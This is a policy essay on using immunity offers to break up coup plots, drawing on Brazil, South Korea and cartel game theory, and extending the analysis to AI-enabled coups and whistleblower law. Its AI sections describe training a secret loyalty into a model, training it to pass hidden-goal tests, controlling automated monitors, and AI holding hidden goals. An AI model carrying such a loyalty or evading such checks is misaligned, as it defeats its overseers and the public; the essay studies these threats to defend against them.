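An open regime allows a convict to work during the day and stay at home at night. Cid was less senior than the others, which might explain some of the gap between their sentences, but it can't explain most of it. Two months later the same court sentenced other lieutenant-colonels, whom it linked to the assassination plan, to more than 20 years.

The result was less certain than the table suggests. The court refused the full pardon that Cid's lawyers had requested, and the chief prosecutor had recommended reducing his sentence by only a third because he had withheld information. One of the five judges, Luiz Fux, voted to convict Cid but acquit Bolsonaro. If two more judges had agreed with Fux, the court would have punished Cid and acquitted Bolsonaro, against whom he had testified.

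Cid's agreement helped to convict the leaders. It can't have broken up the plot, because the plot had already failed when he made it.

### Sentences that politicians can shorten

In a cartel case, the punishment for conspirators who stay silent depends mainly on prosecutors and courts. After an attempted coup, the plotters may still have the support of many voters and politicians, who may be able to change the punishment.

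In December 2025 Brazil's Congress passed a bill to shorten the sentences of people convicted over the coup attempt. Lula vetoed it in January 2026, but Congress overrode the veto. The law stops courts from adding together the penalties for two overlapping crimes, attempting a coup and attempting to abolish democracy by force, and lets prisoners move to a less strict regime sooner. The politician who drafted the lower house's version estimated that Bolsonaro would spend about two years and four months in closed prison, instead of six or seven years.

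Cid still did better, since he didn't have to serve his sentence in a cell. But the law could shrink the difference between his punishment and Bolsonaro's from decades to a few years, and Cid has permanently lost the trust of Bolsonaro's supporters, including many of his fellow officers. A future aide in his position may reasonably wonder whether to say nothing and wait for an amnesty.

The two-conspirator example from the economic models shows how much this could matter. With a penalty of 20, each conspirator prefers silence only if the chance of betrayal is below 29%. If both expect politicians to halve the penalty later, joint silence is worth 8 instead of 6, and a conspirator whose partner reports ends up with −8 instead of −18. Each then prefers silence up to a 55% chance of betrayal, because the same offer of immunity now spares them a smaller penalty.

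In the United States, juries convicted leaders of the Oath Keepers, an armed group, of seditious conspiracy over the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The group's founder, Stewart Rhodes, received 18 years in prison. Several members had pleaded guilty and helped prosecutors. In January 2025 President Donald Trump commuted the sentences of Rhodes and 13 others and pardoned almost everyone else convicted over the attack, which removed most of the advantage that the cooperating members had earned.

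Governments can't easily prevent this, because the power to pardon or to change sentences usually belongs to whoever holds office later.

### South Korea's offers after martial law

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Enough members got inside to vote against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it. The Assembly impeached him, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

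A special prosecutor, Cho Eun-suk, took over the investigation that June with limited time to finish it. In August he asked the National Assembly for the power to offer lighter sentences, or none, to people who surrendered or reported crimes. The Asia Business Daily's *Special Prosecutor for Insurrection Demands Plea Bargaining* reports that his team wanted to copy rules from three existing laws, which cover national security, protection for people who report certain crimes, and financial markets. Investigations of insider trading and price manipulation had reportedly become more active after a similar change to the financial markets law. Critics objected that only courts should decide sentences, and that a prosecutor who could trade leniency for testimony might distort the evidence. The Assembly amended the law the following month, though the newspaper had thought it unlikely to agree easily.

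The new Article 25 allows a reduced sentence, or none at all, for people who surrender, inform on accomplices, or provide important testimony or evidence. Financial News' *Yoon's Side Files Constitutional Complaint Against Special Counsel Act* (2025) reports that Yoon's lawyers challenged both this article and a rule requiring broadcasts of his trial. In October they asked the trial court to refer the two rules to the Constitutional Court; a referral would have suspended the trial. In December they complained to the Constitutional Court directly, arguing among other things that the rules violated his right to a fair trial. The trial went ahead, and in February 2026 the court sentenced Yoon to life in prison.

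It's hard to tell how much the offer in Article 25 achieved, because some of the most damaging testimony came about nine months before the article existed. Within days of the declaration, Hong Jang-won, a deputy head of the intelligence service, told members of parliament about a list of politicians to arrest. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, said Yoon had ordered him to have members dragged out of the chamber.

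Later sentences show no clear reward for cooperation either. In August 2026 a court sentenced five former officers to between 5 and 12 years, according to Financial News' *Kim Hyun-tae, former 707th Special Mission Group commander, sentenced to 12 years* (2026). Kim received the longest sentence, and the judges criticised him for showing no remorse, distorting the facts on his YouTube channel and blaming others. But he had also flown elite troops to the National Assembly and commanded the blockade there, which alone could explain his sentence.

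The court acquitted two other officers. One had helped secure the election commission's server room, but the judges doubted that he knew of any plan to undermine the constitution. An offer of immunity can't persuade someone to report a plot beforehand if he doesn't know he is part of it.

The government made a separate offer to civil servants in December 2025, a year after the declaration. The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Respect TF Implements 'Insurrection Leniency'* reports that officials who disclosed their own involvement before an investigation began would face at most a caution or warning. Those who cooperated early in an investigation could get a lighter penalty. These two stages resemble those of American antitrust leniency, but the offer was open to everyone who came forward in time, and it covered workplace discipline, not criminal charges. A government official said the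 aim was to uncover hidden facts and keep an accurate historical record. Like Article 25, the offer could help the authorities establish what had happened, but it came too late to prevent it.

### Offers that already existed

Brazil and South Korea already had laws that could have rewarded an insider for reporting the plot beforehand. Brazil's 2013 law on criminal organisations lets prosecutors decline to charge a member who is the first to give effective help and isn't the leader. Since 2019, the member must also report a crime the authorities don't know about. This is very close to first-mover immunity, and it covered running an armed criminal organisation, one of the crimes for which the court convicted Bolsonaro and his allies. South Korea's criminal code requires courts to reduce or waive the punishment of anyone who conspires to commit insurrection but surrenders before it takes place.

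No insider seems to have used either law in time. Both plots involved a small circle of loyalists, many of whom owed their positions to the president, and they may have trusted one another. A Brazilian defector would also have had to trust the authorities. The chief prosecutor in late 2022 was Augusto Aras, whom Bolsonaro had appointed, and the law let prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. An aide who went to them with evidence against the president could have ended up without immunity and with his name known to the people he had accused.

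These two cases are some of the best evidence against relying on immunity alone, though two failures can't show that it never works. Few people may have realised that the laws applied to them. Neither government had advertised the laws as a way out for coup plotters, and a president planning a coup would have had little reason to.

The two Brazilian commanders didn't need immunity because they had refused to take part. They told police in 2024 that Bolsonaro had discussed the plans with them in December 2022, but had not made this public at the time. Their refusal probably did more than anything else to stop the coup, but it left the plotters free to look for help elsewhere.

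In November 1978 Lieutenant-Colonel Antonio Tejero and a few other Spanish officers met in a Madrid café to discuss seizing the prime minister's residence while the king was abroad. Officers who had learned of the plan reported it to their superiors, and the authorities arrested Tejero before he could act. A military court sentenced him to seven months and let him keep his rank. In February 1981 he led about 200 armed Civil Guards into parliament and held its members hostage overnight.

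## Whether immunity would make an AI power grab unstable

Catiline needed an army, Yoon needed soldiers who would enter the National Assembly, and the Brazilian plot failed largely because two commanders refused to help. With sufficiently advanced AI, a plotter might need far fewer people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe this threat in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They focus on AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials.

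Such systems could help a plotter in several ways. Leaders could replace staff and soldiers, who sometimes refuse illegal orders, with AI systems that obey one person. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, which might go unnoticed until the army was using those systems. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves, so nobody else could match their planning or hacking. In one imagined scenario, the head of a US government AI project gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a secret loyalty into every later system, so he needs hardly any human accomplices when he eventually orders combat robots to surround the White House.

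Forethought recommends whistleblower protection as a failsafe, with secure reporting channels and a ban on retaliation. It doesn't propose immunity for insiders who have already helped the plot. The case for offering them immunity rests on reasoning from cartels, gangs and coups.

### The people a plotter would still need

In April 2025, Forethought judged that adding a secret loyalty to a prominent AI system would take so much technical work that it would be very hard to do unnoticed. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview, Davidson said he thought the people best placed to do it were those who carry out the last stages of training, which shape a model's personality and goals. Their best option would be to work with the team that tests for hidden goals, but if they could read that team's code, they could train the model to pass the tests without the team's help.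 Davidson said he didn't know exactly how the companies were organised.

The table combines his suggestions with Forethought's.

| Step in a company plot | People who could find out | How a plotter might avoid them |
|---|---|---|
| Train a secret loyalty into the model | Engineers who do the final training | Have AI systems do the work |
| Get the model through safety tests | Internal testers and outside auditors | Read the tests in advance and train the model to pass them |
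| Hide the evidence | Staff who keep the training data, code history and stored models | Restrict access or delete the records |
| Gain control of military systems | Contractors and military reviewers | Use AI so advanced that nobody else can check its designs |
| Use force | Soldiers | Use autonomous weapons |

Many of these people could discover the plot without joining it, and would need only protection from retaliation. Immunity is for people who took part, such as the engineer who trained the loyalty into the model or the manager who deleted the records.

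The later steps may be hard to complete without outsiders. Davidson expects an automated military to consist of hundreds of different AI systems controlling different equipment. Contractors might have people or other AI systems check the designs, and making all of the equipment obey one company might be very difficult.

Immunity would be less effective against a head of state who acted openly. A president could argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, and persuade or pressure officials to agree. An insider would have little to reveal and might not have broken any law. Immunity would work better against a secret plot, especially one inside a company.

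### What an insider would gain by reporting

Consider an engineer who has already helped to build a secret loyalty. An engineer who stays silent gets a share of the winnings if the plot succeeds and a punishment if it fails. One who reports under an offer of immunity avoids the punishment, but may lose a career and friends. The engineer gains by reporting if

*R* − *c* > *sV* − (1 − *s*)*F*

The left side is the value of reporting, and the right side is the value of staying silent.

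- *R* is any reward for reporting.
- *c* is the personal cost of reporting.
- *s* is the chance that the plot succeeds if the engineer stays silent.
- *V* is the engineer's share of success.
- *F* is the punishment if the plot fails.

Suppose, for illustration, that *V* is 100, *F* is 20, *c* is 5 and there is no reward. Reporting is then worth −5. If the plot has a 10% chance of success, silence is worth −8, so the engineer does better by reporting. At 20%, silence is worth 4, so the engineer does better by keeping quiet. The two choices are equal at 12.5%, so immunity alone gives an engineer reason to report only if they think the plot's chances are lower than that. A reward of 30 raises this threshold to 37.5%.

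Without immunity or a reward, the engineer never gains by reporting, because reporting brings a certain loss of 25 (20 from the punishment plus a personal loss of 5), while the engineer would lose at most 20 by staying silent.

In general, the engineer reports if *s* is below (*F* + *R* − *c*)/(*V* + *F*). The next table changes one or two things at a time.

| Version of the example | The engineer reports if the chance of success is below |
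|---|---|
| Immunity, no reward | 12.5% |
| Immunity and a reward of 30 | 37.5% |
| Immunity, with a punishment of 100 for the others | 47.5% |
| Immunity, with a share of success worth 1,000 | 1.5% |
| No immunity and no reward | Never reports |

A heavier punishment for the remaining plotters makes immunity more attractive, as it does in cartels. But somebody who helps to seize a country might expect great wealth and high office for life, a much larger prize than the few more years of high profits a price-fixer hopes for. To win over an engineer who thinks the plot has a 50% chance of success, the government would have to offer a reward of more than 45. At a 90% chance, the reward would have to exceed 93, which is almost as much as the engineer would get if the plot succeeded. A junior helper may accept a smaller reward, because the leader has probably promised them much less.

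The offer is strongest early on, before the model has passed its tests and the army has adopted it, because the plot still looks likely to fail. Each completed step improves the plot's chances and makes silence more attractive. An insider therefore needs to know about the offer when the leader first asks for help, so a government would have to publish it in advance. Davidson encourages AI company employees to decide beforehand what would make them blow the whistle. Someone who has done this may be less likely to go along with a series of small requests until the plot is nearly complete.

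A careful leader could respond by recruiting people late and telling them too little to report. But secrecy makes the work harder to coordinate, and people who learn the truth late may resent having been deceived.

### The number of insiders

If each insider independently has a 5% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is about 92% with 50 insiders and about 23% with five. The 5% is invented, and is far higher than the yearly leak rates that Grimes estimated without assuming any offer of immunity.

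A larger group also changes what each member should do. Suppose the plot has a 50% chance of success if nobody reports, and a single report would end it. If one of 50 insiders thinks each of the other 49 has a 5% chance of reporting, that insider should put the plot's chance of success at only about 4%. That is well below 12.5%, so the insider should report, and quickly, because only the first reporter gets immunity. In a group of five, the chance of success is about 41%, and silence is the better choice. With these numbers, reporting becomes the better choice once the group reaches 29 people. As in the two-conspirator model, fear that others will report can therefore break up a plot whose members would otherwise all have stayed loyal.

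These calculations assume that the insiders decide independently. Real plotters choose people who seem loyal, such as old friends or believers in the same cause. Suppose nine leaders in ten choose 50 helpers who would never report, and the tenth chooses 50 who each have a 50% chance of reporting. The average is still 5% per helper, but the chance that anyone reports falls from 92% to about 10%. With five helpers, that chance would still be about 10%. If leaders are good at judging loyalty, the size of the group may matter very little.

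Insiders also take cues from one another. Davidson describes the political scientist Naunihal Singh's argument that soldiers facing a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters sometimes gather the senior commanders, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait for objections. If nobody speaks, each commander may take the others' silence as support. Similarly, an uneasy engineer in a meeting of apparently enthusiastic colleagues can't safely ask whether anyone else has doubts. A confidential offer of immunity would help because the engineer could accept it without first finding an ally.

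A company can make it harder for a plotter to choose every helper. Forethought recommends dividing model development between separate teams and having several people review all the code. A plotter would then have to deceive or recruit people whom somebody else had hired, probably for their technical skill. The plotter could hardly recruit everyone. Davidson thinks a coup plan would soon be exposed if a company told all its employees about it and asked them to keep quiet.

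### How much of the work AI already does

AI could reduce the number of insiders more than any recruiter could. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure of how much Claude contributes to AI research and development. KSL reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that by August, Claude "led" 26% of this work and at least collaborated on more than 90%, and about 30,000 AI agents were working on the main internal platform at any one time. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the share Claude led had been below 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task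 from general instructions while people supervise. Claude didn't do any of the work fully autonomously.

These figures come from the company itself, and Claude produced the ratings. They also do not mean that a quarter of the potential witnesses have gone, because someone still supervises the work that Claude leads, and a plot might depend on a few tasks that people still do. But a supervisor who gives general instructions and checks the result sees less than an engineer who writes every line of code.

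Colleagues may also see less of each other's work if they ask AI for help instead of each other, which would give them fewer chances to notice something strange. One Anthropic employee wrote that people used to ask each other for small favours, such as help getting a script to run. Claude is faster, the employee wrote, but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration".

People still choose the goals and decide which results to trust, which Anthropic considers their main remaining advantage over Claude. The most senior employees make the biggest of these decisions and may be closest to a plotting executive. Automation could therefore replace the junior engineers, who have the least to gain from a plot, before the senior employees, who have the most.

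Monitoring is largely automated too. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work for further checks each week, and that about 50 of these reach human reviewers. Automated monitoring can cover far more work than people could read, but it leaves fewer people who might notice something suspicious. It would also do little good if the plotters controlled the monitor.

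In late 2026, a company plot would probably still need several knowing helpers. That number is likely to fall as AI takes over more of the work, so an offer of immunity could do more good now than in a few years.

Outside evaluators could replace some of the missing witnesses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. A plotter would not have chosen these people, so they are less likely to share the plotter's loyalties.

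But evaluators can't always publish their evidence. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had a sensible reason, which was that the information could help other developers move faster. But because companies can redact evidence like this, evaluators need a confidential way to report suspected crimes to the authorities.

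### Why helpers might turn on the leader

The example assumes that the engineer wants the coup to succeed, but many engineers would be horrified by it. Suppose an engineer regards success as a loss of 50. Without immunity, the engineer still loses 25 by confessing, and by staying silent loses 20 if the plot fails and 50 if it succeeds. Silence is therefore the better choice until the chance of success rises above about 17%. With immunity, the engineer loses only 5 by confessing, so confessing is always better. Fear of punishment could make even a decent person wait until a plot had become dangerous, and immunity would remove that reason to wait.

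Less principled helpers have reason to doubt the leader's promises. A dictator usually has to keep rewarding generals and officials because he depends on them. Forethought points out that someone who seized power with AI could later replace even their closest allies with loyal AI systems. If the engineer sees only a 20% chance of receiving the promised share, its expected value falls from 100 to 20. Immunity alone then works as long as the plot's chance of success is no higher than 37.5%, so the doubt has the same effect as a reward of 30. A government could encourage this doubt at almost no cost by pointing out how little the leader would need the helpers afterwards.

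The leader could try to reassure helpers by making the AI obey several of them jointly. But each would then have some power over the leader, and all of them would have to trust whoever trained the AI. An engineer who can make an AI secretly loyal to the chief executive might be able to make it loyal to the engineer instead.

Conspirators might not be able to trust the AI either. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, argued that a company able to build an AI with a hidden loyalty should worry that the AI has hidden goals of its own. A comfortable executive might not accept even a one-in-20 chance of handing power to the AI. Davidson wasn't convinced, because the company might have good tests for hidden goals and might already have decided the system was safe enough to use. But he agreed that such worries would make some companies hesitate, particularly about rushing their systems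 into the military.

Old evidence could also expose the plot. Davidson notes that if anyone keeps a copy of the model, a new test could reveal its loyalty five years later. He suggests that companies deposit copies of their models in a secure place outside their control, along with digital fingerprints to prove that these are the models they use. These deposits would make a plot less likely to succeed and give insiders another reason to report. They would also help investigators check a report, because an engineer could tell them which model to examine and how the plotters had hidden the loyalty.

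### When the plotters might win anyway

None of this helps much against three committed people with a nearly finished system. They may trust each other, expect to win and need nobody else. In the original example, if each thinks the plot has a 60% chance of success, staying silent is worth 52. Reporting is worth only 45, even with a reward of 50.

A successful plotter could also cancel the government's promise of immunity, pardon those who stayed loyal and punish the defector. An AI company insider might expect a fellow plotter to become head of state, unlike a cartel member who reports to the authorities.

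Suppose there is a 50% chance that officials ignore the engineer's report, leaving the plot's chance of success unchanged. If the plot then succeeds, the new rulers impose a punishment of 100 on the engineer. Under these assumptions, immunity persuades the engineer to report only if the plot's chance of success is below about 9%, instead of 12.5%. If the punishment is 500, the limit falls to about 4%. An insider who expects officials to disbelieve the report, or to pass it to the plotters, has a good reason to stay silent. A reporting channel outside the leader's control could therefore encourage reporting more than a modest reward would.

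The offer might also change the plotters' plans. Some would hurry, as Darius did, and attack before anyone could inform on them. Others might wait until AI could do the work of the helpers they didn't trust. Either plot could still succeed, but the hurried one would be less well prepared, and the delayed one would give the authorities more time to find it or improve their defences.

Immunity could plausibly break up a plot that needed dozens of people and still had several difficult steps ahead. It would probably fail against a very small group close to success. Its effect on groups in between would depend mainly on how well the leader had chosen the helpers and whether they believed the leader's promises.

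### AI systems that report

Forethought also proposes "AI whistleblowing", meaning that AI systems should alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. An AI system has no criminal liability, so it needs no immunity. It would also be involved in the steps that no longer need a human helper.

Thousands of AI agents differ from thousands of human insiders, however, because copies of the same model will tend to make the same decision. If a plotter trains one model to stay silent, all 30,000 of its copies may do so. An AI system from another company would be a better check, since the plotter may not control its training. Davidson suggests having systems from two companies examine each other for secret loyalties. If each had a 50% chance of catching a suspicious request, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would have a 75% chance of catching it, whereas a second copy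 of the same model might add almost nothing.

False alarms would be a serious problem. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and the company's safeguards blocked more than 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. Even if AI systems wrongly reported only one decision in a million, they would make more than 1,000 false reports a month. Real requests to help with a coup could also be hard to recognise. Forethought notes that some steps towards a coup look like lawful lobbying or ordinary security work, and that a pattern may emerge only over many sessions. Researchers who study secret loyalties might need to build one into an AI system deliberately.

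A reporting system could filter alerts before a person sees them, but the plotters must not control the filter, and the alerts must not go only to the chief executive. The company should also say openly that its AI systems may report users. Davidson is wary of employees secretly altering a model to prevent coups, because this closely resembles inserting a secret loyalty.

An executive might use a model without these safeguards. AI companies sometimes train such models for internal research, and Forethought recommends restricting access to them or not training them at all. If every available model refused to help and reported the request, the executive would need engineers to remove the safeguards, and perhaps others to hide the change. The plot would then depend on human helpers again, and the offer of immunity could tempt them to report it.

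Reports from AI systems could also make the helpers more nervous. Suppose an insider thinks a plot has a 40% chance of success, and the government offers immunity and a reward of 30. The insider stays silent, because reporting is the better choice only if the chance of success is below 37.5%. If there is also a 30% chance that an AI system has already alerted the authorities, and the alert would stop the plot, the chance of success falls to 28%. The insider now does better by reporting, and has to hurry, because immunity may no longer be available once investigators have acted on the alert.

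## Who could promise immunity to an AI company insider, and for which crimes

Immunity is valuable only to someone who fears prosecution. Cartel members can benefit from leniency as soon as they agree on a price, because the agreement itself is a crime. But an engineer who helps with the early stages of an AI power grab may not have broken any law.

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company in San Francisco asks an engineer to train the company's next model to be secretly loyal to him. The company owns the model and can largely train it as it likes. The engineer has permission to use the company's computers, so she isn't hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the main federal computer-crime law doesn't cover people who misuse information they have a right to access. The plotters are likely to be committing crimes once they deceive buyers or officials,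 destroy evidence or prepare to use force.

| Step in the plot | Federal crimes it could involve |
|---|---|
| Train a secret loyalty into the company's own model | Possibly none |
| Sell the model while hiding the loyalty from customers | Wire fraud |
| Assure military reviewers that the model has no hidden loyalties | False statements, contract fraud, perhaps sabotage |
| Delete training records to frustrate an investigation | Obstruction of justice |
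| Use the model to break into other organisations' systems | Computer crime |
| Agree to overthrow the government by force | Seditious conspiracy |

Seditious conspiracy, much like the crime of rebellion in Spain, requires a plan to use force, so it might not apply to a group that quietly took control through software the government had bought.

If the engineer knows that the chief executive plans to deceive the army, and agrees to help, she could be guilty of conspiring to commit fraud before anyone has sold the model. But she may not know how a prosecutor would see her part. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) discuss a company that releases a dangerous model and misrepresents its safety tests. They think it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law, though a prosecutor might successfully bring charges after a disaster because some American criminal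 laws are very broad.

An engineer who is unsure whether she has committed a crime may follow a lawyer's advice to say nothing. Immunity for any offence connected with the plot would help her, but not a colleague who is sure he is innocent and mainly fears losing his job.

If there were no punishment to escape, the self-interested engineer in the previous section's example would gain by reporting only if there was a reward. A law against building secret loyalties into widely used AI systems would therefore make immunity more valuable to early helpers. Without an offer of immunity, though, the law could backfire by giving people who had already helped a new reason to keep quiet. It would also need an exception for researchers who build such systems to study them.

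### Existing offers to guilty individuals

In 2024 several federal prosecutors' offices began publishing promises not to prosecute individuals who report certain crimes. Under NDCA (2024), the policy of the US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, an insider can get a non-prosecution agreement by voluntarily reporting a crime that the Justice Department doesn't know about. The insider must also disclose all their own crimes, give up the proceeds and help prosecute somebody at least as culpable. The district includes San Francisco and Silicon Valley, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters.

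The current policy of the office that covers Manhattan (SDNY, 2025) is similar. So is *The Criminal Division's Pilot Program on Voluntary Self-Disclosures for Individuals* (DOJ, 2024), which the Justice Department runs from Washington. *DOJ Whistleblower Programs* (Graves and Mackey, 2026) describes a fourth programme, which Graves launched as US Attorney for the District of Columbia.

| Programme | Covered crimes most relevant to an AI plot | People and conduct excluded |
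|---|---|---|
| Northern California | Corporate fraud, theft of intellectual property, fraud involving public funds | Chief executives, finance chiefs, elected officials, heads of public agencies; violence, terrorism, national security |
| Manhattan | Fraud, obstruction, false statements | Leaders and originators, top executives, elected and senior appointed officials; violence, terrorism |
| Criminal Division | Deceiving the US government over federal contracts, bribing officials | Organisers and leaders, chief executives, finance chiefs, government officials; violence, threats, terrorism |
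| District of Columbia | Nearly all non-violent federal crimes | Leaders and originators, heads of organisations, elected and senior appointed officials; violence, terrorism, national security |

The California programme probably wouldn't help the engineer in the most serious case, a secret loyalty in a military system, because that would almost certainly implicate national security, which rules out the promise. The Criminal Division's programme fits better, because it covers deception over federal contracts at companies with 50 or more employees and has no general exclusion for national security. But if a charge needs approval from another part of the department, the division can't offer an agreement on it without that approval. Sabotage and seditious conspiracy charges generally need approval from the National Security Division. The engineer might therefore get a promise about the fraud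 but not about the more serious crimes.

These programmes come close to first-mover immunity because the department must not already know about the crime, but they have no published marker system. The insider or a lawyer sends in a form, and in California and New York a committee of senior prosecutors then considers it. The Californian policy leaves the decision to the office's "sole discretion", gives the insider no enforceable rights and doesn't bind any other office. Prosecutors can also make agreements with people who don't meet the conditions, but an insider can't count on that. Companies faced a similar problem under the antitrust policy of 1978, and few applied.

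Gershel (2026), in *Whistleblower Programs*, points out that the New York policy makes employees race their own company to report, since an employee loses the promise if the company reports first. A company whose chief executive leads the plot is unlikely to report it, but its lawyers might if they found out. Gershel also thinks that excluding top executives from the policy divides them from their subordinates. That could be useful against a plot, because a helper would know that prosecutors' offer was open to them but not to the leader.

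The programmes are probably still in force. SDNY's was on its website in June 2026, and NDCA's was in September. In March 2026 the Justice Department replaced its offices' separate policies with a single one, according to *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* (National Law Review, 2026), but that policy covers companies that report themselves. Graves and Mackey expect the programmes for individuals to last because they cover crimes such as fraud, which every administration wants to prosecute. Still, the programmes began as pilots, and the offices that created them can withdraw them.

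### Laws that protect AI whistleblowers

Whistleblower laws could help an innocent colleague who fears for his job. But many cover only reports of illegal conduct, so they wouldn't protect him if the plotters haven't broken the law yet.

| Law or proposal | Status | Covers dangers that break no law? |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | In force | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, but only certain catastrophic risks |
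| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill before the US Congress | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Apparently not |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Protection for reports under the AI Act due from August 2026 | Only in part |
| EU Code of Practice for AI models | Voluntary commitment by companies | Yes, for systemic risks |

None of them gives immunity to someone who took part in a crime. An employee who took part may still be able to claim protection from retaliation, but the employer could argue that it fired the employee for the misconduct, not the report.

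SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage risk if they reasonably believe their company's activities pose a catastrophic danger. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists the risks the law covers, including weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks and AI systems that escape the control of their developers or users, but not a power grab by people. A lawyer could argue that a model that secretly obeys the chief executive has escaped its users' control. The danger would also have to meet a threshold, which *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives as more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The engineer who trains the model's secret loyalty might not count as risk staff.

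She may have a better route through the older section 1102.5, which protects any employee in California who reports a suspected violation of the law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how the company protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes, including those by insiders. If a company's framework banned secret loyalties, building one would violate SB 53, and any employee in California could report it with legal protection. The company would risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Adding such a ban would be an easy improvement and wouldn't need a new law.

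The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would protect employees and contractors across the United States. It covers reports of a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, so a report about a planned power grab would have a good chance of qualifying. But it protects only a "lawful act" of reporting and doesn't excuse earlier crimes. In June 2026 two senators proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

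The Great American AI Act looks weaker. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, mentions only reports of violations of federal AI law. For three years, the draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models. That could remove SB 53's protection for reports of dangers that break no law, although section 1102.5 would probably survive as a law of general application. But *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), also from Trahan's office, describes the draft as a way to make leading state protections national. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that many observers doubted the draft would pass the House.

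In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against staff who tell the authorities about systemic risks. The Whistleblower Directive offers stronger, enforceable protection, but mainly for reports of breaches of EU law, including acts that defeat the law's purpose. It also frees whistleblowers from liability for making the report, and for how they obtained the information, unless they committed a separate crime to get it.

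American law has a similar but narrower rule. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that since 2016, people have had immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends broader immunity, covering criminal and civil liability for any protected disclosure. This is the closest published proposal to the immunity this report considers, but it protects people only for reporting, not for their earlier part in the plot.

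### What 30 whistleblowers feared

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers people who exposed wrongdoing in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. The cases were drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Many of the results are ranges because the sources didn't settle every case.

Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had been complicit in the wrongdoing. At least 87% had a moral motive, though most probably had other motives too. At least a third seemed to hold a grudge. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Fear of legal consequences discouraged at least 17%, and the evidence was unclear for another 43%.

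All 30 people in the study eventually reported, so it can't show how many others stayed silent because they feared prosecution. Suppose 100 insiders fear prosecution and another 100 don't. If 10 of the fearful insiders and 40 of the others report, only 20% of those who report will have feared prosecution, even though fear reduced reporting in the first group by three-quarters. The figure would also be 20% if fear had no effect and only a fifth of insiders felt it. The study's 17% is therefore compatible with immunity mattering a lot or hardly at all.

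The figure for complicity is more useful, because it shows that people who took part sometimes report. But complicity isn't always a crime, and a few of these people may have had legal protection. The moral motives are encouraging too, since many engineers would presumably object to a coup. Beri and Baker say they checked whistleblowers' accounts against other people's, but famous whistleblowers may still be more principled than most insiders.

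Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, and at least 83% ended up reporting outside it. Starting inside would be dangerous if the chief executive led the plot. The US Justice Department's Corporate Whistleblower Awards programme now makes starting inside more attractive. Gershel explains that a person who reports internally has 120 days to tell the department and still keeps the date of the internal report. This is sensible for ordinary fraud, but an offer aimed at power grabs should direct insiders straight to an outside authority.

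### Making the promise binding

A promise from one prosecutor may not stop another from bringing charges. In 2007 the US Attorney in southern Florida agreed with Jeffrey Epstein that "the United States" would not charge his potential co-conspirators. Prosecutors in New York still charged Ghislaine Maxwell in 2020. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the agreement bound only the Florida office, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Maxwell's case in 2025. An AI engineer would therefore want a promise from the whole Justice Department.

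The insider would also want a promise of immunity from California, because state and federal prosecutors can each charge the same conduct, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Gamble v. United States* (2019). Without a new law, her lawyer might have to negotiate with the Justice Department, the state's attorney general and perhaps a local district attorney, and each conversation would increase the risk of a leak.

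Congress could probably solve both problems. In 1954 it allowed courts to compel testimony about treason, sabotage, espionage and sedition in return for complete immunity from prosecution. The Supreme Court upheld this law in *Ullmann v. United States* (1956) and decided that the immunity also covered state charges, because Congress could limit the states' power to protect national security. Congress replaced the law in 1970 with the use immunity that applies today. The old law covered witnesses forced to testify, so nobody knows whether the courts would accept the same protection for volunteers. But the Supreme Court's reasoning seems to apply to them too.

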